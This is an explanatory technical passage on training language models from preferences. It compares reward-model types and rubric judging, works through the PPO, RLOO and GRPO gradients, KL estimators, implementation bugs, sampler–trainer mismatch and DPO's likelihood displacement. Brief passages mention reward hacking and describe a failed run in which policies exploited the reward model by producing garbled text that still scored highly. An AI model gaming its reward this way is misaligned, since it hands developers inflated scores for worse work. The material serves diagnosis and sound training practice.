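A standard reward model scores a response in one reading, while a generative one can first work through a calculation or check each instruction in writing. Developers can prompt an ordinary language model to do this or train one specially. Lambert notes that generative models have tended to score lower than standard ones on reward model benchmarks, but the two types now score close to each other in Chen and colleagues' comparison. JudgeBench, in the last column, tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers.

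| Reward model | How it judges | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | One score | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | One score | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RRM-32B | Trained to reason first | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RM-R1 32B | Trained to reason first | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted language model | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
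| Auto-Rubric (Qwen3-32B) | Written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | Written criteria and tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

The underlying model seems to matter more than the special training. With only a prompt, Qwen3.5-27B beat both models trained to reason before judging, which are older. An 8-billion-parameter model that gives a single score still nearly matched the best system, at a fraction of the cost per answer. The only closed models Chen and colleagues tested date from 2024, so their comparison doesn't show how well the strongest current models judge.

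The benchmarks in the table may also overstate how well standard reward models perform. IF-RewardBench tests how well a judge ranks several answers by how closely they follow instructions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the correct order, and 0 means none. The Skywork model scored 0.13, Qwen3.5-27B 0.41 and Skill-RM 0.52.

### Scoring against written criteria

Writing down the criteria makes a judgement easier to inspect and lets a developer correct a bad criterion without collecting new comparisons. A model can write criteria for every prompt, but Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that this can make judgements worse. They tested Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2 without the Ties questions, so their figures are not comparable with those above. Its accuracy was 57.0% with no criteria and 50.6% with criteria it had written. Even Rubric-ARM, a system trained to write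 criteria and judge by them, did slightly better when its judge ignored the criteria.

Yue and colleagues used an AI model to classify the failures. The most common problems were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were rigid or irrelevant (24.1%). They attribute these problems mainly to writing the criteria before seeing any answers. For example, a rubric for a history question might include criteria for dates and causes but none for penalizing an answer that invents a treaty.

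Their alternative is a fixed set of guidelines for each subject area, which tells the judge what to check first and how to settle conflicts between criteria. They have a language model draft several versions using 100 labelled examples, then keep the version that judges those examples best. These guidelines raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.0% to 70.5% and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, from 68.3% to 86.8%. Some of the largest gains were in safety, where Qwen3-8B rose from 69.6% to 93.3%. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so the guidelines may partly have taught the judge that benchmark's standard for when to refuse. Teaching a judge a particular standard would still be useful to a developer with a clear policy on refusals.

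Chen and colleagues also found that a judge's performance depends on how it uses criteria. Pasting a large collection of criteria and other resources into Qwen3.5-27B's prompt lowered its average on the three benchmarks from 83.9 to 81.0. Skill-RM uses the same kind of material but has the judge choose what is relevant and record evidence for each criterion before deciding, which raised the average to 86.2.

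Written criteria work best where the requirements are explicit. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a method that learns its criteria scored 81.9% on RewardBench 2's precise instructions, while a Skywork model that gives a single score got 64.1%. On safety, the criteria scored 72.4% and the Skywork model, which its developers had trained on comparisons made for safety, scored 96.7%. A developer could reasonably use written criteria to judge how well a model follows instructions and a standard reward model to judge safety.

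The evidence from policy training is more limited. Chen and colleagues used Skill-RM as the reward for training a model to follow instructions and compared the result with VerIF, a similar method with a different reward. The policy trained with Skill-RM averaged 45.9 on three tests, compared with 44.7 for VerIF, and the two tied on one of the tests. The gain is small, and Skill-RM takes more compute.

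Scoring answers by criteria can also bring back the problem of low reward variance. A judge that checks five yes-or-no criteria and counts how many are met can give only six scores. If all the policy's answers to a prompt meet exactly four criteria, they get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however accurate the judge is.

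## Running the reinforcement learning

Once the reward model can distinguish better from worse among the answers the policy is likely to write, the developer can use it to train the policy. The mathematics of this stage is short, but the software is harder to get right, and some bugs ruin a run while barely showing up in the usual logs.

### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

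J(π) = average reward of answers from π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the KL coefficient. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so the two terms fit into one:

J(π) = average over answers y from π of { r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] }

The best policy follows the exponential rule from the discussion of sycophancy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

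where the rescaling factor Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π equals π*.

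Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the better answer's probability by e, about 2.72, and the other's by 1. After rescaling, the better answer has a probability of 73%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the better answer's probability is more than 99.99%.

Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A value of β copied from another training setup is therefore of little use unless the two reward models give scores on a similar scale.

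Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Training instead moves the policy towards π* in small steps, and where to stop is a separate decision.

### The policy gradient

Leave the KL penalty aside for a moment. The average reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all answers, and its gradient with respect to the policy's weights is

∇J = sum over y of r(y) ∇π(y)

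This sum also covers every possible answer. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), and

∇J = average over y from π of r(y) ∇log π(y)

A program can estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling a few answers from the policy, multiplying each answer's ∇log π(y) by its reward and taking the mean. The method uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from a reward model, a unit test or a person's rating.

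The estimate is right on average but very noisy. If all answers score between 100 and 101, each update strongly raises the probability of whatever the policy happened to write, and the one-point difference in quality shows only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score in the earlier examples, reduces this noise. The subtraction does not change the gradient on average, because the average of ∇log π(y) equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. The score minus the baseline is called the answer's advantage.

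Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt. A common baseline for each answer is the average score of the other three, called the leave-one-out baseline.

| Answer | Score | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 |

The loss for this prompt is −¼ × [1.33 log π(A) − 1.33 log π(D)]. Reducing it makes A more likely and D less likely, while B and C have no effect. For a token in A with a probability of 0.4, the push on its raw score is ¼ × 1.33 × (1 − 0.4), or about 0.2. The learning rate, often a few millionths, keeps the change to the weights small.

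Leaving out an answer's own score keeps its baseline independent of that answer, so the estimate stays unbiased. Including that score would give advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1, which have the same signs but are a quarter smaller.

The same calculation can include the KL penalty. With β = 0.05, suppose log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] is 10 and the other three answers are as likely as they were under the reference model. The penalty lowers A's score from 2 to 1.5. A's advantage falls to 0.83, B and C get 0.17 each, and D gets −1.17. The update still favours A, but less strongly, because the policy already makes A much more likely than the reference model did.

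### What PPO adds and what RLOO and GRPO drop

Every token of answer A gets the same weight in this update, whether or not it helped. PPO assigns credit token by token, using a value model that predicts the reward still to come from the prompt and the answer so far. In the simplest version, if the value model predicts 1.0 before a token and 0.4 after it, that token's advantage is −0.6, even when the rest of the answer is good.

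Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They initialised the value model as a copy of the reward model, which improves the early updates, and found that the trained value model behaved like a reward model that scores every token.

PPO also makes it safer to reuse answers. Writing answers is slow, so developers often sample a large batch and take several gradient steps on it. After one step, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage A by the ratio ρ = π/π_old, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. It then maximises

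min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.40 and a positive advantage earns nothing more once it reaches 0.48. One with a negative advantage stops counting once it falls to 0.32. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps its full gradient, so training can still correct it. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not forbid one, because updates for other tokens alter the same weights.

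REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the update in the table above, without a value model or, in its basic form, clipping. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also drops the value model but keeps the clipping. It uses the average reward of the whole group as the baseline and usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Value model's prediction | Other answers to the prompt | All answers to the prompt |
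| Advantage | Differs by token | Same for the whole answer | Same for the whole answer |
| Clipping | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual place of the KL penalty | Reward, token by token | Reward, whole answer | Loss |
| Models to hold, with a learned reward | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This suits pass-or-fail rewards better than learned ones. Scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 get the same weights as 2, 1, 1 and 0, so a difference that may be noise in the reward model counts as much as a real one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model trained with GRPO for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, describes a version that subtracts the average but does not divide.

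PPO is worth using when a developer can generate only one answer per prompt, or when answers are long and a good value model can locate the mistakes. But the value model is another large model to store, train and tune, and Huang and colleagues had to move the reward and reference models off the GPU to fit PPO for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. RLOO is the simplest choice when answers are short and the developer uses each batch once. GRPO suits runs that reuse batches or train on answers from a slightly older version of the policy. Lambert thinks many of these algorithms can be tuned to suit a given task, and that the data matters more than which one is used.

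### Estimating the KL penalty

The KL divergence, another average over all possible answers, also needs an estimate. Two formulas are common. For each token the policy writes, let q = π_ref/π, the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

K1 = −log q
K3 = q − 1 − log q

The earlier example of KL divergence shows how K1 and K3 differ if the two answers are single tokens, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. K1 is 0.59 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no", while K3 is 0.14 and 2.39. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.37, the true divergence. K3 is never negative, and it varies much less than K1 when the two models are close. If the policy had moved only to 0.55 and 0.45, K1 would be 0.095 for "yes" and −0.105 for "no", while K3 would be 0.004 and 0.006,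 against a true value of 0.005.

A formula can estimate the divergence correctly and still push the policy the wrong way. Changing the weights alters the average divergence by changing both the estimate for each answer and how often the policy writes that answer. If the program subtracts the estimate from the reward, the gradient reflects only the change in how often answers appear, whereas if it adds the estimate to the loss, the gradient reflects only the change in the estimates.

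In the example, a correct penalty should make "no" more likely again. The table shows the average push on the raw score of "no" for β = 1, with positive numbers making "no" more likely. The last column gives training results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which compared all four arrangements.

| Estimator and place | Push on "no" | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
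| K1 in the reward | +0.20 | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Biased | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | +0.40 | Biased | Stable |

Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. In the loss, K1's gradient averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign. "No" gets a penalty of 2.39 because the policy writes it too rarely, and the penalty makes it rarer still. K3 in the loss pushes the policy in the right direction but with the wrong strength, because its gradient is that of a different measure, the token-by-token divergence of the reference model from the policy.

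Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The policy generated five answers to each problem, and RLOO was used to compute advantages from a verifiable reward. With K1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more stable but also became unstable at β = 1. With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

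Both stable arrangements improved the models, but K1 in the reward did better. For Qwen with β = 0.05, it scored an average of 6% higher, in relative terms, than K3 in the loss on two mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, it scored 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference, even after measuring the policies' randomness and their distance from the reference model.

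They also tested putting the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which accounts for both effects and makes the gradient unbiased. For a one-token answer, K3's gradients from the reward and the loss add up to exactly the gradient from K1 in the reward. Runs with the estimator in both places also outperformed runs with K3 only in the loss.

The algebra holds for any source of reward, but the size of the gains may depend on the source. Lower values of β gave better results in these experiments, and in a separate test on code reasoning the run with no KL penalty did best. That is plausible when an automatic check supplies the reward. A learned reward model has more errors for the policy to exploit, so the penalty matters more in RLHF, and one that pushes the policy the wrong way or not at all could do more damage.

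Many GRPO programs put K3 in the loss by default. *DeepSeek-V3.2* points out that K3's gradient has no upper limit when the policy gives a token a far lower probability than the reference model does. If the policy gives it 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, a single appearance of the token gets a weight of about 500, compared with about 6 for K1 in the reward. DeepSeek's correction multiplies K3 by π/π_old before differentiating, which restores the missing half of the gradient and allows for answers sampled from a slightly older policy. Another option is K2, ½(log q)². Its average is not the true divergence, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that its gradient in the loss is unbiased when the answers come from the current policy.

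K1 in the reward is the sensible default for a new run. The choice is often one or two settings in a training library, so the library's arrangement is worth checking.

### Faults in handling text and scores

Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 implementation details that affected their reproduction, several of which concern the special token that marks the end of an answer. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size.

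Answers in a batch differ in length, so the software fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens and ignores the padding during training. A common shortcut is to use the end token as padding. The SFT loss then ignores the real end tokens as well, so the model doesn't learn to stop and its answers run on to the length limit. Using a separate padding token fixes this.

Training adjusts the reward model's output only at the end token, so its outputs at other positions are meaningless. In one summary that Huang and colleagues examined, the output was 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 one token earlier and between −1.8 and −7.0 at the other positions they showed. If a program reads the wrong position, it gives the policy rewards unrelated to quality. A developer can catch this error by scoring a few finished answers outside the training program and comparing those scores with the program's.

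An answer that reaches the length limit has no end token, and so no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed reward of −1, which also encouraged the policy to finish within the limit. This worked as a penalty because they had shifted the reward model's scores so that summaries written by people averaged 0. If ordinary answers scored −3, a fixed −1 would reward the policy for never stopping. In the logs, the average reward would rise while fewer answers finished.

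Dividing the reward scores by their standard deviation before subtracting the KL penalty changes r/β and therefore the optimal policy. Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but at equal lengths they did about as well as policies trained without it.

Masking errors occur when the software treats padding as text. Programs usually pad prompts on the left when the policy generates text and pad the full text on the right when the reward model trains, so the mask has to change between the two. A quick test is to score the same examples with left padding and with right padding. Huang and colleagues found a harmless average difference of about 0.0005 for their largest reward model. A difference of half a point would suggest that the reward model is treating padding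 as text.

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, makes the same policy give the same answer a different probability on each pass. PPO's ratio then differs from 1 before any update, and the KL estimate includes differences not caused by learning. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three stages.

"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT, the reward model and PPO at every model size, without tuning it. This worked well for the larger models. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries were preferred to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But at 1 billion parameters, two runs ended up far from the reference model and produced poor summaries, so a learning rate that works at one size is only a starting point for another. If the KL divergence and the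 share of clipped tokens both climb steeply in the first few updates, the obvious thing to try is a lower learning rate.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large training systems use a fast sampler, such as vLLM, to generate the answers and a separate trainer to compute the gradients. Both programs load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The answers therefore come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained.

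*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch with VeXact, a sampler built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. In one comparison, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics with either vLLM or VeXact as the sampler, with nothing else changed. With vLLM, the run improved at first but began to fail after step 280. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, and the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534.

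The usual log of the KL divergence may not show the problem. In a smaller GRPO run, the trainer recomputed the probabilities of the sampled tokens, as is common. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while estimates of how far each update moved the policy stayed nearly flat. Using the sampler's own probabilities instead prevented the later complete collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. In the first ten steps on another dataset, 17.3% of tokens moved in the direction opposite to the one implied by their advantages, compared with none when using VeXact.

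Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced much of the disagreement to the number format. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of values but keeps few digits, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 covers a smaller range more precisely, and its next number after 1 is about 1.0010. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers roughly 24 times smaller.

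They tested the change on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should learn to solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. In FP16, training reached 99%. The differences between algorithms almost disappeared in FP16, which suggests that some reported advantages of one algorithm over another may reflect how well it tolerates a faulty set-up.

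Researchers still dispute whether precision is the root cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows with gradient noise as training proceeds, and reports stable training after lowering the learning rate whenever answers suddenly became longer. Both explanations can be true, because rounding may introduce the initial error and training may amplify it. The VeXact experiments show that removing the numerical differences is enough to keep a run stable, and Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse.

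The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token uses, so that the two programs in effect run different models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes recording which subnetworks the sampler used and using the same ones in training, which DeepSeek found crucial for stability. When the sampler excludes very unlikely tokens, DeepSeek also records those exclusions and applies them in training, so that both programs use the same set of tokens.

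If some mismatch remains, the standard correction multiplies each token's gradient by k, the trainer's probability for the token divided by the sampler's. This is correct on average, but it gives a few tokens very large weights. Most developers therefore cap k at a fixed value or discard answers with a large total mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, doing both gave results close to the exact sampler's.

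Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object that a fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about. They measure the disagreement as the difference ε between the two programs' log-odds for a token, which gives

k = p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

where p is the trainer's probability. If ε is 1.5, k is 2.74 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.03 for one with p = 0.99. A cap of 2 would cut the uncertain token's weight and leave the confident one alone, although the two programs disagree about both equally. Their method uses a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where the developer sets λ, so the limit tightens as confidence rises. It had the best average on five mathematics tests for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

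The easiest precaution is to use the same number format in both programs, and to make it FP16 if the model's values fit its range. Very large models may exceed that range. Nearly all the experiments used mathematics problems with long, automatically checked answers. The mismatch accumulates over an answer, so an RLHF run on short chat replies is probably less affected.

### What to log

Two quick tests can expose a broken set-up before an expensive run. One is to reward the policy for writing shorter answers, which any working system should learn within a few steps. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a new training program that failed this test because rounding differences made PPO clip tokens whose probabilities had not really changed. The other test, from Qi and colleagues, is to train on problems the model can already solve some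 of the time.

During the run itself, these quantities are worth recording:

| Quantity | Healthy values | What a departure warns of |
|---|---|---|
| PPO ratio and share of clipped tokens, before the first update | Exactly 1 and 0 | Dropout left on, a masking error or a precision fault |
| Gap between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities, average and largest | Small and steady | Mismatch that may lead to collapse |
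| Reward model's score, separate from the KL penalty | Gradual rise | A sudden jump may be reward hacking |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Positive, rising slowly | Fast growth suggests overoptimisation or a high learning rate; a negative average suggests a faulty penalty |
| Spread of scores among answers to the same prompt | Clearly above zero | Too little reward variance to learn from |
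| Length of answers and share with an end token | Steady length, nearly all finished | Length bias, faulty end-token handling or approaching instability |
| Size of the gradient | No sudden spikes | Extreme weights on a few tokens |
| Value model's prediction error (PPO only) | Falling, then steady | Advantages that are mostly noise |

Even a tiny deviation of the ratio from 1 matters at the first step, when the policy has not changed. *Common Pitfalls*, from the documentation of verl-omni, a training library for image and video models, describes an average ratio of 0.99996 with all the clipping on one side, and traces it to a program that stored its samples with too few digits. A large share of clipped tokens later in training is more serious. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a GLM-5.2 run in which clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with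 exactly matching probabilities had no clipping and stayed stable.

A negative KL average is a warning sign because the true divergence cannot be negative. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains a different type of language model, a diffusion model, the K1 estimate fell sharply below zero while the gradient grew out of control. K3 would not show this sign because it is never negative, so logging K1 is useful even when training uses another estimator.

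You can't tell from the total reward whether a run has succeeded. In Huang and colleagues' two failed 1-billion-parameter runs, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, on summaries of at most 53 tokens. With β = 0.05, the penalty subtracted only about 2.5 and 4.3 points, and the reward model's scores were high enough to keep the total reward above that of the healthy runs. But GPT-3.5 preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, because the policies had started running words together without spaces. Someone reading a few dozen answers at regular intervals would have noticed.

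## Training directly on comparisons without reinforcement learning

Many of the faults described above come from generating answers during training and scoring them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both steps by training the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss almost as simple to run as the one for SFT.

### From the optimum to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, solved for the reward:

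r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

RLHF learns r and then searches for π*. DPO works backwards: it treats the policy in training as if it were already the optimum, and uses this equation to find the reward for which that would be true. Nobody can compute Z, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers share a prompt and therefore the same Z, which cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

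loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)] )

where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The quantity β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the policy's implicit reward for an answer, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. Such constants change neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

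At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The two pushes can interfere, so the margin may widen without the chosen answer becoming more likely. Both are weighted by β times the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the wrong order. That probability falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 1. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

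As in RLHF, the smaller β is, the further the policy must move to fit a given preference.

### What DPO saves

PPO keeps four models in memory, while DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Because the answers are fixed, a developer can unload the reference model after computing its probabilities once. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this in its experiments. DPO also has no value model, no KL estimator to choose, and no sampler whose probabilities could differ from the trainer's. The main settings left are β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

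DPO matched or beat PPO in the original experiments. On Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, with each policy at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random its choices are). People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. The PPO baseline for dialogue was weak because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a public PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a small base model, and used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO.

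They also reported that DPO needed almost no tuning, but later users have not always found this to be true. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge. This became less common when they raised epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that damps updates when gradients are close to zero.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

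The DPO loss depends only on the margin, and very different policies can have the same margin. The table shows two such policies for β = 0.1.

| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change, rejected | Margin | Loss | Chosen answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 7.4 times higher |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 63% lower |

The second policy writes the preferred answer about a third as often as before, yet its loss is no worse. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The probability removed from the two answers must go to other answers, and the comparison contains no information about which ones.

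Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why the KL penalty doesn't prevent this. They prove that the DPO loss follows both from the intended objective and from one in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for the second objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability.

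Displacement can be harmless, as when "Yes" loses probability to "yes". But Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that the probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Their analysis suggests that this happens because the update moves the model along the difference between its internal vectors for the two tokens. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the shared part cancels, and what remains can point towards something unrelated or opposite.

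The same thing happened in a more realistic test. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of a set of unsafe prompts twice, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The model already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, its refusal rate on those prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models did similarly badly on held-out prompts.

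*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also occurs on held-out comparisons. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Only a few answers are correct in these tasks, so probability that shifts away from them is likely to go to a wrong one. DPO does not always cause this decline, since Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both improved at mathematics after it.

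One remedy is to add an SFT term, −α log π(y_c), to the loss. With α = 0.1, the first policy in the table gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.1, so training now favours the first. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely kept the chosen answers' probability from falling. But Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from it when they trained on mathematics with fresh answers, because the chosen answers had barely become less likely.

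Another remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. Razin, Malladi and colleagues measure similarity with

CHES = h_c · h_r − ‖h_c‖²

where h_c and h_r are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The higher a group's CHES score, the more the chosen answers' probability fell, while a count of the edits needed to turn one answer into the other predicted nothing useful. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates. An SFT term also prevented the drop but raised them less.

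Pipano and colleagues change the penalty by dividing each answer's β by π/π_ref. When an answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which resists further decline. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

The problem may not show in the usual training logs, because the margin grows and accuracy improves in both rows of the table. Developers should log the chosen answers' log-probability separately and read what the policy writes. In any case, accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to the quality of the policy's own answers. In one experiment on HH-RLHF in *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), that accuracy kept rising while the policy's win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell.

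### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

DPO and RLHF use the same comparisons and the same model of preference, and under ideal conditions they produce the same policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the case where the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, training always finds the exact optimum, and the policy network can represent DPO's best solution. Both methods then find the reward function that best fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning converts that function into the policy DPO would have found directly. Sampling new answers cannot add information about people's preferences, since their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

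To test this in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. They trained on these pairs with DPO too, using the same settings, so only the data differed.

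Online training still beat offline DPO, as judged by GPT-4o, when both started from the SFT model and took the same number of steps. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the number of human comparisons varied. Poor tuning was not the cause, as the researchers had spent a long time on the settings for offline DPO and got much higher scores with it than earlier work had.

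Swamy and colleagues examined five explanations.

| Possible reason that online training wins | Evidence against it as the full story |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are more useful to learn from | Their labels contain no new human information, so this leaves the mechanism unexplained |
| Offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference model | Other studies added a KL penalty on fresh samples, and part of the gap remained |
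| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both used the same optimiser; nearly tripling the prompts for online training barely helped |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Online training still helped when every comparison used answers from the SFT model alone |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | True in their tests, but they were also better on familiar answers, which needs explaining too |

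They accept that some of these factors contribute, especially the weak hold that offline DPO has on the reference model.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one. They argue that a neural network with limited data learns simple functions more easily than complicated ones, so a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for judging summaries. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the policy's token probabilities, and the model must account for everything that might follow a token to get its probability right.

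Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't need a large network.

The explanation also predicts that online training loses its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Anyone who knew the human-written summary well enough to apply this measure could copy it out. With this judge, online training brought no improvement, and a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

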